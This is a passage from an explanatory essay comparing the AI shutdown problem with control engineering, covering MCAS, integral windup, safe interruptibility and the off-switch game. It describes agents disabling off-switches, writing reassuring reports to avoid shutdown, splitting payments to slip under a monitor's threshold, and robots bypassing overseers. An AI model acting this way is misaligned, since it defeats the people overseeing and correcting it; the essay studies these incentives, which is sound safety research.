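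An agent causes trouble at those limits. The calculation assumes an agreed set-point and a thermometer that measures the distance from it. If the reactor could send the controller a false reading of zero error, the controller would not cool it, and an error of 1 degree would grow to more than 6 in ten minutes. The calculation also assumes that the engineer has listed everything the plant might do. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem and design for justified worst-case events, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same approach for AI but admit that a list with adequate coverage may be hard to draw up.

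Finally, the calculation assumes that the plant cannot interfere with the cooling pipe. An engineer could drop this assumption by adding to the set a reactor that closes its own cooling valve. In that reactor *k* is always 0 and the error grows by 20 per cent a minute whatever the controller does, so no controller works for the enlarged set. Robust control can represent a plant that disconnects its controller, but the engineer must prevent the disconnection by some other means.

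### A thermostat for values?

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed treating the alignment of self-improving AI as a feedback control problem. He compared the usual approach to sending a rocket to Mars by aiming it perfectly at launch. Small errors would grow until the rocket missed by millions of kilometres, so real spacecraft measure and correct their drift on the way. Developers would likewise not need to give an AI perfect values at the outset if they could keep measuring and correcting those values as the AI changed. Behavioural tests and inspections of the AI's internal workings would act as sensors, and further training would be one way to correct it. Millidge also pointed out that simple controllers, such as thermostats, often manage complicated systems, and that developers could avoid harmful delays by pausing the AI after each round of improvement.

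One critic objected that a controller needs a defined set-point and a reliable measure of the distance from it, but that nobody can define the set-point for an AI's values except vaguely or reliably measure how far a given model is from it. If developers could do both, the critic added, they could adjust the model's weights until the distance disappeared and would not need control theory. Another objected that nobody knows the dynamics of self-improvement, whereas engineers know the physics that lets them steer a rocket.

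The critic's last step goes too far, because gradually adjusting the weights while monitoring the distance is itself feedback control. Perrier's worked example models training this way. But the missing sensor is a serious objection, and Millidge himself lists the set-point and the means of observation among the open questions.

The starting point of his plan matters more for the shutdown problem. He wants to begin with a model that is already well aligned and corrigible, and he expects it to help its controller, or at least not to work against it. A pause after each round of improvement is also a shutdown request, which the model has to accept. The plan might keep a corrigible system from drifting, but developers would first have to solve the shutdown problem for the initial system.

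### MCAS

Automation can work against its operators without having any motive. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down when the aeroplane appeared to be pitched too steeply. It took the angle from one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading soon after take-off. MCAS stopped when the pilots used the switches on their control columns to raise the nose, but it could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches, because the reading was still high. Both aeroplanes crashed, and 346 people died.

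The software contained no model of the pilots or of what they wanted. It ran the same rule each time, as a thermostat does, though a witness who knew nothing about it might have concluded that it was resisting correction.

The aeroplane also had an off-switch, a pair of cockpit switches that cut electric power to the motor MCAS used. The Ethiopian crew threw them, but by then the aeroplane was far out of balance and flying very fast, and they could not move the control surface by hand. The flight data indicate that they restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. ISO's rule that a stop must not create additional hazards is hard to meet in the air, because an aeroplane in flight has no safe state to enter when the power is cut.

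Bloomfield and Rushby classify the crashes as a failure of requirements. The designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, and the software behaved as specified. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once in each event. This ordinary fail-safe engineering was a suitable remedy because MCAS would never look for another way to lower the nose, whereas the agent in the button example would look for a way around such limits if it gained by doing so.

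### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety (the study of accidents as failures of whole systems), argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, as MCAS did. The Tesla crash at Williston is an even clearer case of reliability without safety. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automation was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path and could not do so. The car would have hit the truck even if every part had worked as specified. An unreliable part can also be harmless, like a fuel valve that often loses its current and closes.

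For this reason Leveson looks for hazards in the whole system. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Designers cannot control the surroundings, but they can often prevent the state. For an AI agent, one such state would be having write access to the code that stops it. An analyst could list this as a hazard and remove it without knowing whether the agent would use the access. This approach may be the most useful part of system safety for work on the shutdown problem, because it does not require predicting what the agent will want.

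Dobbe also sets out four conditions that any controller, human or machine, must meet. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe the process, and a model of how the process behaves. The Lion Air pilots wanted to keep the aeroplane in the air and had controls that moved the nose, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their flight manuals, so they had no model of what kept pushing the nose down. A stop button gives an overseer only a way to act. An overseer who cannot see or does not understand what an agent is doing may not know when to press the button, even if it works.

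Leveson traces many accidents to a mismatch between the process and the controller's model of it. Such mismatches usually come from neglect, as when a manual leaves something out. In the button example, the agent itself may have an incentive to create the mismatch.

### A plant that models its own off-switch

Much of this engineering works the same way on an AI agent as on a lathe. Like the fuse in the heater's supply, a relay that cuts the power to a computer works whatever the software does. Expiring permissions, separate monitoring equipment and tests under realistic conditions are also useful. For a program like MuZero, which cannot interfere with its own shutdown, these measures may be enough.

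Suppose the agent in the button example has a hard-wired button that it cannot block. Leaving the button alone is worth 6, as before. The agent can also write a reassuring progress report, which reduces its payoff by 1 but lowers the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.1. Writing the report is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the agent writes it, whether or not the report is true. The wiring still works, but the agent has influenced the person who decides whether to press the button. HSE's estimate that an operator fails one time in 10 applies to operators whom nobody is trying to mislead.

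Engineers could respond by having someone check the reports, then closing the next route they thought of. This is how they treat foreseen failures, and it works when the failures don't depend on the protection. A pressure vessel behaves the same way below 48 bar whether or not a trip is set at 48. An agent that knows about a trip can plan around it. If a monitor stops it for any payment above £1,000, it can make two payments of £999. The stop system has then changed the behaviour of the plant it protects, so data engineers collected before installing it no longer describe that plant.

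Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to look for routes to its off-switch. Fail-safe design and robust control have no method for producing one, since they take the plant's behaviour as given and design around it. A designer who does not change the agent's motives has to keep every route to the off-switch out of its reach, and could try to do this by putting a trusted monitor and a backup controller between the agent and the world.

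## Is safe interruptibility the old problem of manual override?

Fail-safe engineers protect the switch and don't try to change an agent's motives. Some machine learning researchers have instead looked for ways of learning that never give the agent a motive to resist. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how people could keep stopping a robot while it learns, without the stops becoming part of what it learns. Process engineers have long had a similar worry about controllers that keep calculating while an operator runs the equipment by hand.

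### Learning from interrupted trips

Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns 10 and sorting earns 6 (their rewards multiplied by ten). It rains half the time, and when it rains a person stops the robot midway and carries it in, so the trip earns 0. The designers got the rewards right and want the robot to go out. But trips outside now earn only 5 on average, so a robot that learns this will stay in.

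Whether it learns this depends on the method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target. Leaving out the discount that makes later rewards count for less, the targets are:

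Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′

Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot takes next

Here *r* is the reward from the step and *s′* is the state that follows.

Midway through a trip, the robot can carry on, which earns 10, or turn back, which earns 0. Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a forced choice, in which the person makes the robot turn back. Sarsa and Q-learning both learn values of 10 for carrying on and 0 for turning back, but they learn different values for going out. Sarsa's target for going out is 10 after a dry trip and 0 after a wet one, so its estimate settles around 5 and the robot stays in. Q-learning's target is the value of the better midway action, which is 10 in any weather, so the robot keeps going out. If both estimates are 5 and α is 0.1, a wet trip lowers Sarsa's to 4.5 and raises Q-learning's to 5.5.

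Sarsa estimates the earnings correctly. While the interruptions last, the Q-learning robot earns 1 less on every trip than it would by staying in. Orseau and Armstrong accept that loss because they regard the rain stops as external to the task.

Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. In the modified version, called Safe-Sarsa, the target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person forced on it. As that policy comes to favour carrying on, the target approaches 10.

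### A button that must sometimes fail

Their general model of an interruption has three parts. An initiation function determines when to interrupt, for example when an operator sends a signal or the robot nears a cliff. An interruption policy sets what the robot does while interrupted, such as stepping back. The third part is the probability θ that the robot obeys.

The robot has to ignore some presses while θ rises towards 1, which is odd in a safety device. If people interrupted it at every opportunity, it would never find out what lies beyond the point where they stop it. One schedule that satisfies their proof is θ = 1 − c/log t at step *t*, where the logarithm is natural and *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, the robot would still ignore about one press in 14 after a million steps, and an emergency stop that did this would fail ISO 13850. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether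 θ could rise faster.

Under their definition, a robot is safely interruptible if, once interruptions stop, what it has learned from all its experience, interruptions included, would in the long run do as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. This must hold for any initiation function and any interruption policy. Q-learning meets this definition under the usual conditions for convergence, which include a finite MDP in which the robot can get from any state to any other. A shutdown that nobody reverses violates that condition.

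Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down. The result relies on treating the interruption as a change to the agent's own actions, so that its model of the world includes no loss from being stopped. A power cut, by contrast, is an event in the world that an agent can learn to predict.

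### A heater that lurches

In process control, the trouble starts with a sum. A controller that sets a heater's power in proportion to the error supplies no heat at zero error, so the room settles below its set-point. Engineers correct this by adding a running total of past errors, the integral term. Let the power, in per cent, be

u = 10·e + I

where *e* is the error in degrees and *I* grows by *e* every minute. If the room needs 40 per cent power to stay at 20 °C, the total settles at 40 and the error at 0.

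Now a person switches the heater to manual and holds it at 15 per cent, and the room sits at 18 °C for an hour. The controller keeps running and adds 2 to its total every minute, so *I* grows from 40 to 160. When the person switches back to automatic, the controller calculates an output of 10 × 2 + 160 = 180 per cent, and the heater jumps from 15 to its maximum of 100. The total falls only while the room is too warm, and getting it back to 40 takes at least 120 degree-minutes of excess heat, for instance 3 degrees too warm for 40 minutes. Engineers call this integral windup.

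Sala (2023) explains in the Spanish lecture slides *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"* that an integrator is unstable whenever its output has no effect on the error. This happens in manual mode and when a heater or valve reaches its limit. Engineers call the fix anti-windup when the equipment has reached a limit, and bumpless transfer when a person hands back control.

One fix is to stop adding to *I* during the override, but *I* then stays at 40 and the heater still jumps to 60 per cent when control returns. A better fix is to set *I* so that the controller's output matches the person's setting. At 18 °C the proportional part is 20, so setting *I* to −5 makes the output 15. When control returns, the heater starts from 15 per cent and climbs by 2 points a minute. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller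 that does this automatically.

These cures are old, and engineers have had to relearn them. According to *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on controllers of this type, designers built anti-windup into early analogue machines as a "trick". Much of that knowledge disappeared when manufacturers moved to computers, partly because nobody had documented it well, and engineers took a while to appreciate anti-windup again.

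### Recording what actually happened

In both problems, a person overrides a system that keeps updating an internal record, and the override must not spoil that record. The problems are the same to that extent, and part of the old solution also applies to safe interruptibility.

The closest match is in lecture slides by Johansson, of the Swedish university KTH, about controllers that run a simulation of the system they control while controlling it. If the controller's output is 180 per cent power but the heater delivers only 100, a simulation that assumes 180 no longer matches the room. The remedy is to use the power the heater actually delivered in the simulation.

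Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had to make the same correction to a learning agent in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid-based test worlds from DeepMind. In the off-switch world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route crosses a cell that, half the time, freezes the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A detour crosses a button that disables the freeze. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the agent isn't frozen, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. Frozen episodes score −100, so the direct route averages −29 and an agent that maximises reward presses the button. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the direct route and leave the button alone, and they judged safety on uninterrupted episodes only.

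They trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted, but only after a small change to the code. The change made Rainbow learn from "up" when it chose "left" and the interruption replaced it with "up". Otherwise it would have learned that "left" often fails in that cell. The warehouse robot has the same weakness. If its log recorded "carry on" as the action that led to the 0 from a wet trip, even Q-learning would value carrying on at 5, and the robot would stay inside.

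Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, trained a Q-learning agent that learned to disable the button used to interrupt it. The agent earned 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. When a simulated person touched the button, they moved the agent away by remote control. Riedl and Harrison proposed switching the agent into a simulated world during interruptions, where it could continue its task.

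Pausing the sum carries over less well to a learner. The equivalent is to discard the data from interrupted steps, which Orseau and Armstrong warn is likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a ramp makes the robot slip on one trip in ten, and an operator steps in only on those trips. Without the data from those trips, the ramp looks safe.

### Learning to avoid the override

Bumpless transfer assumes that the controller cannot influence when it is overridden. The heater's formula stays the same however often people switch to manual, so the worst it can do is lurch when automatic control resumes. A2C could influence the override, and it used the button to avoid it. In a learner, a corrupted record can therefore lead to behaviour that prevents the next override, which does not happen with windup.

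The learner can do this without touching a button. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car gets more reward for going fast, so it learns to tailgate. Adam's controls still work, but he does not dare use them, even when there is snow on the road.

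Two cars could each use a method that is safely interruptible on its own and still not be safely interruptible together, because each also learns from interruptions to the other. Suppose two agents each earn 1 when they pick the same number, 0 or 1, and agent B, left alone, picks 0 nine times in ten. If an operator forces B to pick 1 in half the rounds, agent A's average reward for picking 0 falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and A cannot tell why. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents that can see each other's actions avoid the problem if they explore enough and use a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning's. Agents that see only their own actions need a signal that marks the interrupted steps so that they can discard them. The bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned of does not arise in this model, because the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the actions, not on what happens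 next.

### Which learners avoid it

Leike and colleagues thought the two gridworld agents differed because A2C learns about the policy it follows, while Rainbow can learn about the best policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not predict which methods respond to overrides. Safe-Sarsa, for example, learns about its own policy but ends up behaving like Q-learning. A method's response depends on whether the forced action enters its learning target. For the warehouse robot, the methods compare as follows.

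| Method | What it counts after the robot goes out | Value of going out | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best midway action | 10 | To go out |
| Safe-Sarsa | A midway action from its own policy | 10 | To go out |
| Sarsa | The midway action that took place | 5 | To stay in |
| Direct reward maximisation | The total reward of the trip | 5 | To stay in |

Direct reward maximisation methods try out whole policies and keep those that score well. Langlois and Everitt find that these methods give an agent two kinds of incentive to get around an override. The agent may steer towards situations with less oversight, for instance by disabling an off-switch in advance, or it may disguise its current behaviour, for instance by making its policy look easier to interpret than it is. Sarsa gives an agent only the first kind of incentive, but according to the survey *Causal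 Machine Learning* (2022), that is enough for the agent to try to disable the off-switch.

The drawback of ignoring overrides is that an agent that cannot learn from changes to its actions also cannot learn that it has damaged itself. Another of the 2017 gridworlds contains a flask of whisky that gives a reward of 5 but makes the agent act at random most of the time afterwards. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around the flask when Leike and colleagues gave it Sarsa's learning rule instead.

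*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models in the off-switch world without telling them the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the safety measure, close to the best possible 42. But in its reasoning it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect, and after a freeze it concluded that it had picked the object up. GPT-4.1-mini's score of about −46 is not evidence of resistance either, because the model was mostly failing to find the goal. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so a model that never reached the goal scored −50, while one that pressed the button and went on to the goal would have scored about 38.

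### What indifference leaves out

Yudkowsky's short reference article *Interruptibility* (2017) classes the problem as one part of corrigibility. The button example shows that solving this part is not enough for corrigibility. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button values leaving it alone at 10 and blocking it at 9, so the agent leaves the button alone. But it has no reason to protect the button. If blocking added 1 to the value instead of subtracting 1, perhaps because the button stood in the way of the shortest route, blocking would be worth 11 and the agent would do it. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would also repair a broken button.

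Such an agent would also not prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is interrupted at 2 a.m. every night and ought to put its work in order beforehand. They think this case may need "a completely different solution", since the agent has to expect the interruption without resisting it.

Their guarantee also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. An agent that already has a model of the button and uses that model to plan still compares 6 with 9. It would have a reason to keep the button working only if it gained something from the press, such as information about what people want.

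## Is deference in the off-switch game a form of dual control?

In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, because a press is evidence about what a person wants. Since about 1960, control engineers have worked on a problem that sounds similar, called dual control, in which each action both steers an uncertain system and reveals information about it.

### A robot that can ask first

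*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a person. Suppose it books travel and has found a flight, but does not know how much the booking is worth to the person, who cannot write down their preferences completely. The robot has three options. It can book at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling its off-switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the booking and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

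Suppose the robot believes the booking is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always allows good bookings and stops bad ones, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits.

These numbers resemble the button example, where people also pressed with probability 0.4 and leaving the button alone was also worth 6. But in that example a press stopped the agent from earning 10, whereas here it saves the robot from a mistake that would lose it 10.

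A press has this effect only if it depends on the value of the booking. If lightning switched the robot off four times in ten, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than acting is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the press is random, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

The first theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" holds for any belief the robot might have about the value of its action. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never expects to do worse by waiting for that decision than by acting at once or switching itself off, and it expects to do strictly better if it thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain about the action gains nothing by waiting, and it will not wait if it also thinks the person might decide wrongly.

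### When the person makes mistakes

Now let the person err at rate *e*, stopping a good booking or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

and the robot waits only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent confident that the booking is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if *e* is below 0.05. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting waits only if it expects the person to be wrong less often than it would be itself. The error rate in this calculation is the robot's estimate, so a robot that wrongly thinks a careful person is careless will bypass them.

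The robot is more willing to wait when a bad booking would do more harm. If a bad booking loses 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95 per cent sure the booking is good values acting at 4.5 and waiting at 9.5 − 14.5e. It now waits for anyone who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The person is more likely to decide correctly when more is at stake. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

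Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the robot proceed, and π′ measures how quickly that probability rises with the true value of the action. C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the overrides not being random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the overrides would cause if they were random, like the lightning. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should have a negative Δ, because the car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler's choices have little to do with whether the car is driving well.

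Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do not assume a bell curve. For any belief and any pattern of human error, they find that five numbers determine what the robot does: the probability that the action is good, its average gain if good, its average loss if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each of the two cases. Their calculation implies that the robot prefers waiting to acting when the losses it expects the person to prevent exceed the gains it expects the person to block.

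A confident robot may defer to an overseer because that person rarely blocks good bookings, which is an awkward reason if the person also misses many bad ones. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that a booking is good, and stands to gain 10 if it is and lose 10 if it isn't. A lax overseer who misses half of the bad bookings but blocks only 2 per cent of the good ones prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 and blocks an expected gain of 0.95 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.19, so the robot defers. A strict overseer who catches every bad booking but blocks a tenth of the good ones prevents an expected loss of 0.5 and blocks an expected gain of 0.95, so the robot bypasses them. For much the same reason, plant operators bypass safety systems that trip too often.

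Designers might try to make the robot wait by giving it more doubt than the evidence supports. Suppose that 95 per cent of its bookings are good and the person errs one time in ten. A robot that believes only 60 per cent are good will wait and earn 8.5 on average, instead of the 9 it would earn by acting. Too little doubt also lowers its earnings. If 60 per cent of the bookings are good and the robot believes that 95 per cent are, it will act and earn 2 on average, instead of the 5 it would earn by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

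### Steering and probing

The Soviet engineer Aleksandr Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" in 1960–61. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations, while dual control also takes future observations into account. A dual controller must both steer the system towards its target and disturb the system to learn how it responds.

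The simplest plant with this problem has one unknown number. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use

y = θ·u + v

where *u* is the input, *y* the measured output, *v* random noise with variance 1, and θ the unknown gain, which sets how strongly the input affects the output. Imagine an unmarked dial that heats batches of liquid. Turning it by *u* warms a batch by θ·u degrees, and a negative θ means that the dial cools the batch. The controller wants to warm every batch by 10 degrees, and its cost is the square of the amount by which it misses.

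Suppose the controller's belief about θ has a mean *m* of 1 and a variance *P* of 1. It could treat θ as exactly 1 and turn the dial by 10, an approach control theorists call certainty equivalence. Its uncertainty about the gain then adds 10² × 1 = 100 to the expected cost and the noise adds 1, for a total of 101. If it turns the dial by only 5, it expects to fall short by 5 degrees, which adds 25. The uncertainty adds another 25 and the noise adds 1, for a total of 51. The input with the lowest expected cost for a single batch is 10m/(m² + P), which is smaller when *P* is larger, an effect control theorists call caution.

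Caution can prevent learning. After the controller turns the dial by *u* and reads the thermometer, the variance of its estimate falls from *P* to *P*/(1 + *Pu*²), so it learns more from a larger turn and nothing if it leaves the dial alone. If *m* is 0 and *P* is 1, the controller does not know which way to turn the dial, and the cautious input is 0. It therefore leaves the dial alone, learns nothing, and makes the same choice for every later batch.

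The controller would do better to probe, turning the dial to see what happens. The table gives the expected costs for two batches, assuming the controller chooses the cautious input for the second, when learning can no longer help it.

| Turn for the first batch | Expected cost of first batch | Expected cost of second batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 | 202 |
| 1 | 102 | 67 | 169 |
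| 3.5 | 113 | 30 | 143 |
| 10 | 201 | 13 | 214 |

The best first turn is about 3.5. It makes the first batch worse by about 12 and the second better by about 71. A turn of 10 gives the controller even more information, but it makes the first batch too much worse to be worthwhile.

### Why engineers seldom compute the best controller

The best first input is awkward to calculate even with two batches. The second batch has an expected cost of 1 + 100P/(m² + P), where *m* and *P* describe the controller's belief after the first. The controller has to average this cost over every possible thermometer reading, and the average has no elementary formula. With a third batch, it would have to find the best second input for every belief it might hold after the first batch, average the results, and then choose the first input. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step in this way and gives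 the optimal controller in principle, but exact formulas are generally unavailable even for this one-number plant.

Economists have studied the same problem with several unknown gains. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, trace it to a 1972 paper by Edward Prescott on the conflict between good results now and experiments that improve future results. Nicholas Kiefer and Yaw Nyarko later proved that an optimal policy exists when the inputs and costs are bounded. Most work since then has used numerical methods or approximations. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) reports that researchers have even called the optimal dual controller "impossible" to calculate for real processes.

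There are exceptions. In *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, Rantzer (2025) found an explicit solution for a class of systems in which the controller knows the effect of its inputs except for the sign, much like the unmarked dial. He designed for the worst disturbances and gains instead of averaging over them. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) extends the result to a wider range of systems with a single input.

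Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse gave a condition under which a controller can ignore probing. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains, if the controller's inputs don't affect how uncertain it will be later, it gains nothing by choosing them in order to learn. The dial example doesn't meet this condition, because the size of the turn affects the later uncertainty.

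### What an answer is worth

Probing a system and asking a person a question are both ways of getting information, and the same theorem explains why either can be worthwhile. An agent that gets information before acting can choose the best action for each thing it might learn, instead of the single action with the highest expected value given what it already knows. It could also ignore the information and act as it would have anyway, so, leaving aside any loss from obtaining it, information cannot lower the agent's expected value. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967. David Blackwell had already shown in the early 1950s how to compare sources of information. Roughly, one source is at least as good as another for every decision if the second could be produced by adding noise to the first.

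In the flight example, the robot can get 2 without information and 6 with a perfect answer, so the answer is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their first theorem as exactly analogous to this result. They compare their game with economic models of employers and employees, but they don't cite Feldbaum or any later work on dual control.

Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and expects to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that a robot might not value learning, in which case its uncertainty about people's preferences would give it no reason to wait. Anyone relying on the off-switch game therefore has to show that training will produce a robot that values information and is uncertain about those preferences.

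### Advice and a veto

Both problems concern a decision-maker that does not know something relevant to its payoff and has an action that would tell it more.

| | Dual control | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | Gain of the plant | Value of the action to the person |
| Action that brings information | A larger turn of the dial | Waiting |
| Signal | A noisy thermometer reading | A press, or no press, by a fallible person |
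| Who decides after the signal | The controller | The person |

In the terms of control theory, the robot's waiting is probing rather than caution. The robot values a 60 per cent chance of +10 and a 40 per cent chance of −10 the same as a certain 2, so uncertainty alone does not make it hesitate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent in an MDP can ignore uncertainty about its reward and act on the average if it has no way of learning more, which is certainty equivalence. The off-switch gives the robot a way of learning more, and so a reason to wait. Unlike the first turn of the dial, waiting loses nothing in their game, though it would lose something if the reply were slow.

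The most important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that a controller reading a thermometer still decides what to do, while the robot in the off-switch game leaves that decision to the human. Good's theorem applies to advice, which the recipient may ignore, but an off-switch gives the human a veto over the robot's action.

Suppose the 60 per cent robot thinks the person errs 45 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 1.5, less than the 2 for acting. Asking the same person for advice is worth 2, because the robot can ignore the answer. If the 95 per cent robot thinks the person errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 8.5 and advice is worth 9. Even after hearing "no", this robot would put the chance that the booking is good at about 0.68 and go ahead.

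Advice is never worth less than a veto, since a robot that receives advice can always do as the person says. This is a problem for the game if the robot has a fourth option, to disable the switch, ask the person, and then decide. If the person would still answer the same way, this option is never worse for the robot than waiting, unless disabling the switch reduces the payoff. When it reduces the payoff by 1, as in the button example, and the person never errs, waiting is worth 6 and the fourth option 5. The robot then keeps its switch because disabling it reduces the payoff, not because the robot is uncertain.

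The same difficulty arises if the robot can learn about its objective from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has no such sources, and that a robot with them might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference depends on where the robot's information comes from and on whether its confidence matches the evidence. Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition has a similar consequence for controllers. A robot that will learn as much about its user from their emails as from their answer has no informational reason to wait for the answer.

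### When the robot has seen more than the person

A person with an off-switch has to judge what the robot is about to do, whereas a thermometer does not need to understand the plant. In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the person and the AI different information. Both still want the same outcome, and the person makes the best decision they can with what they know.

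In their main example, an AI has a piece of code that would delete some files for the person. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, 1.0 or 2.0. Only the AI knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
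| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and accepts on version 2.0, where it is 2. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The AI and the person do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. Under this policy, which is the best one, the AI bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time. When it does wait, the person can infer that the code is new.

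Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait and still get the best payoff if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. If instead the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to wait. Between these two cases, giving either side more information never lowers the best payoff, as Good's theorem would suggest, but it can make the AI wait less.

"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" shows that giving the person better information can make the AI defer less. In its example, there are three possible versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the AI always to wait, and the average payoff is 1. When the person sees the whole number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, which has an average payoff of 4/3, compared with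 7/6 if it always waited. In other examples, giving the AI less information also makes it wait less.

If the AI in the first example could tell the person which code it had, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2, and the AI could always wait. But a channel too narrow to carry everything the AI has seen can make it wait less than it would with no extra channel. The report must also be true. An AI with the same payoff as the person has no reason to lie, but the agent that wrote a reassuring progress report to avoid a button press did.

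These results describe the best possible pair of policies, which Garber and colleagues prove is NP-hard to find, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the game grows. Designers of such AI systems would probably have to approximate it, as designers of dual controllers do. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often real systems would face cases like these.

### Learning preferences from examples

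In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about what its action is worth, but the game does not include how it formed that belief. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the person sends the robot information. In their risotto example, the person states preferences between pairs of recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates how much they would like each amount. It then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the best known one, or defer to the person.

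The person's judgements are noisy, so they sometimes prefer the worse of two similar recipes. Under this model, a robot with no remaining uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain one defers if it expects to gain enough from the person's choice. If sending messages also reduces the payoff, a robot without uncertainty does not defer even to a person whose judgement is perfect.

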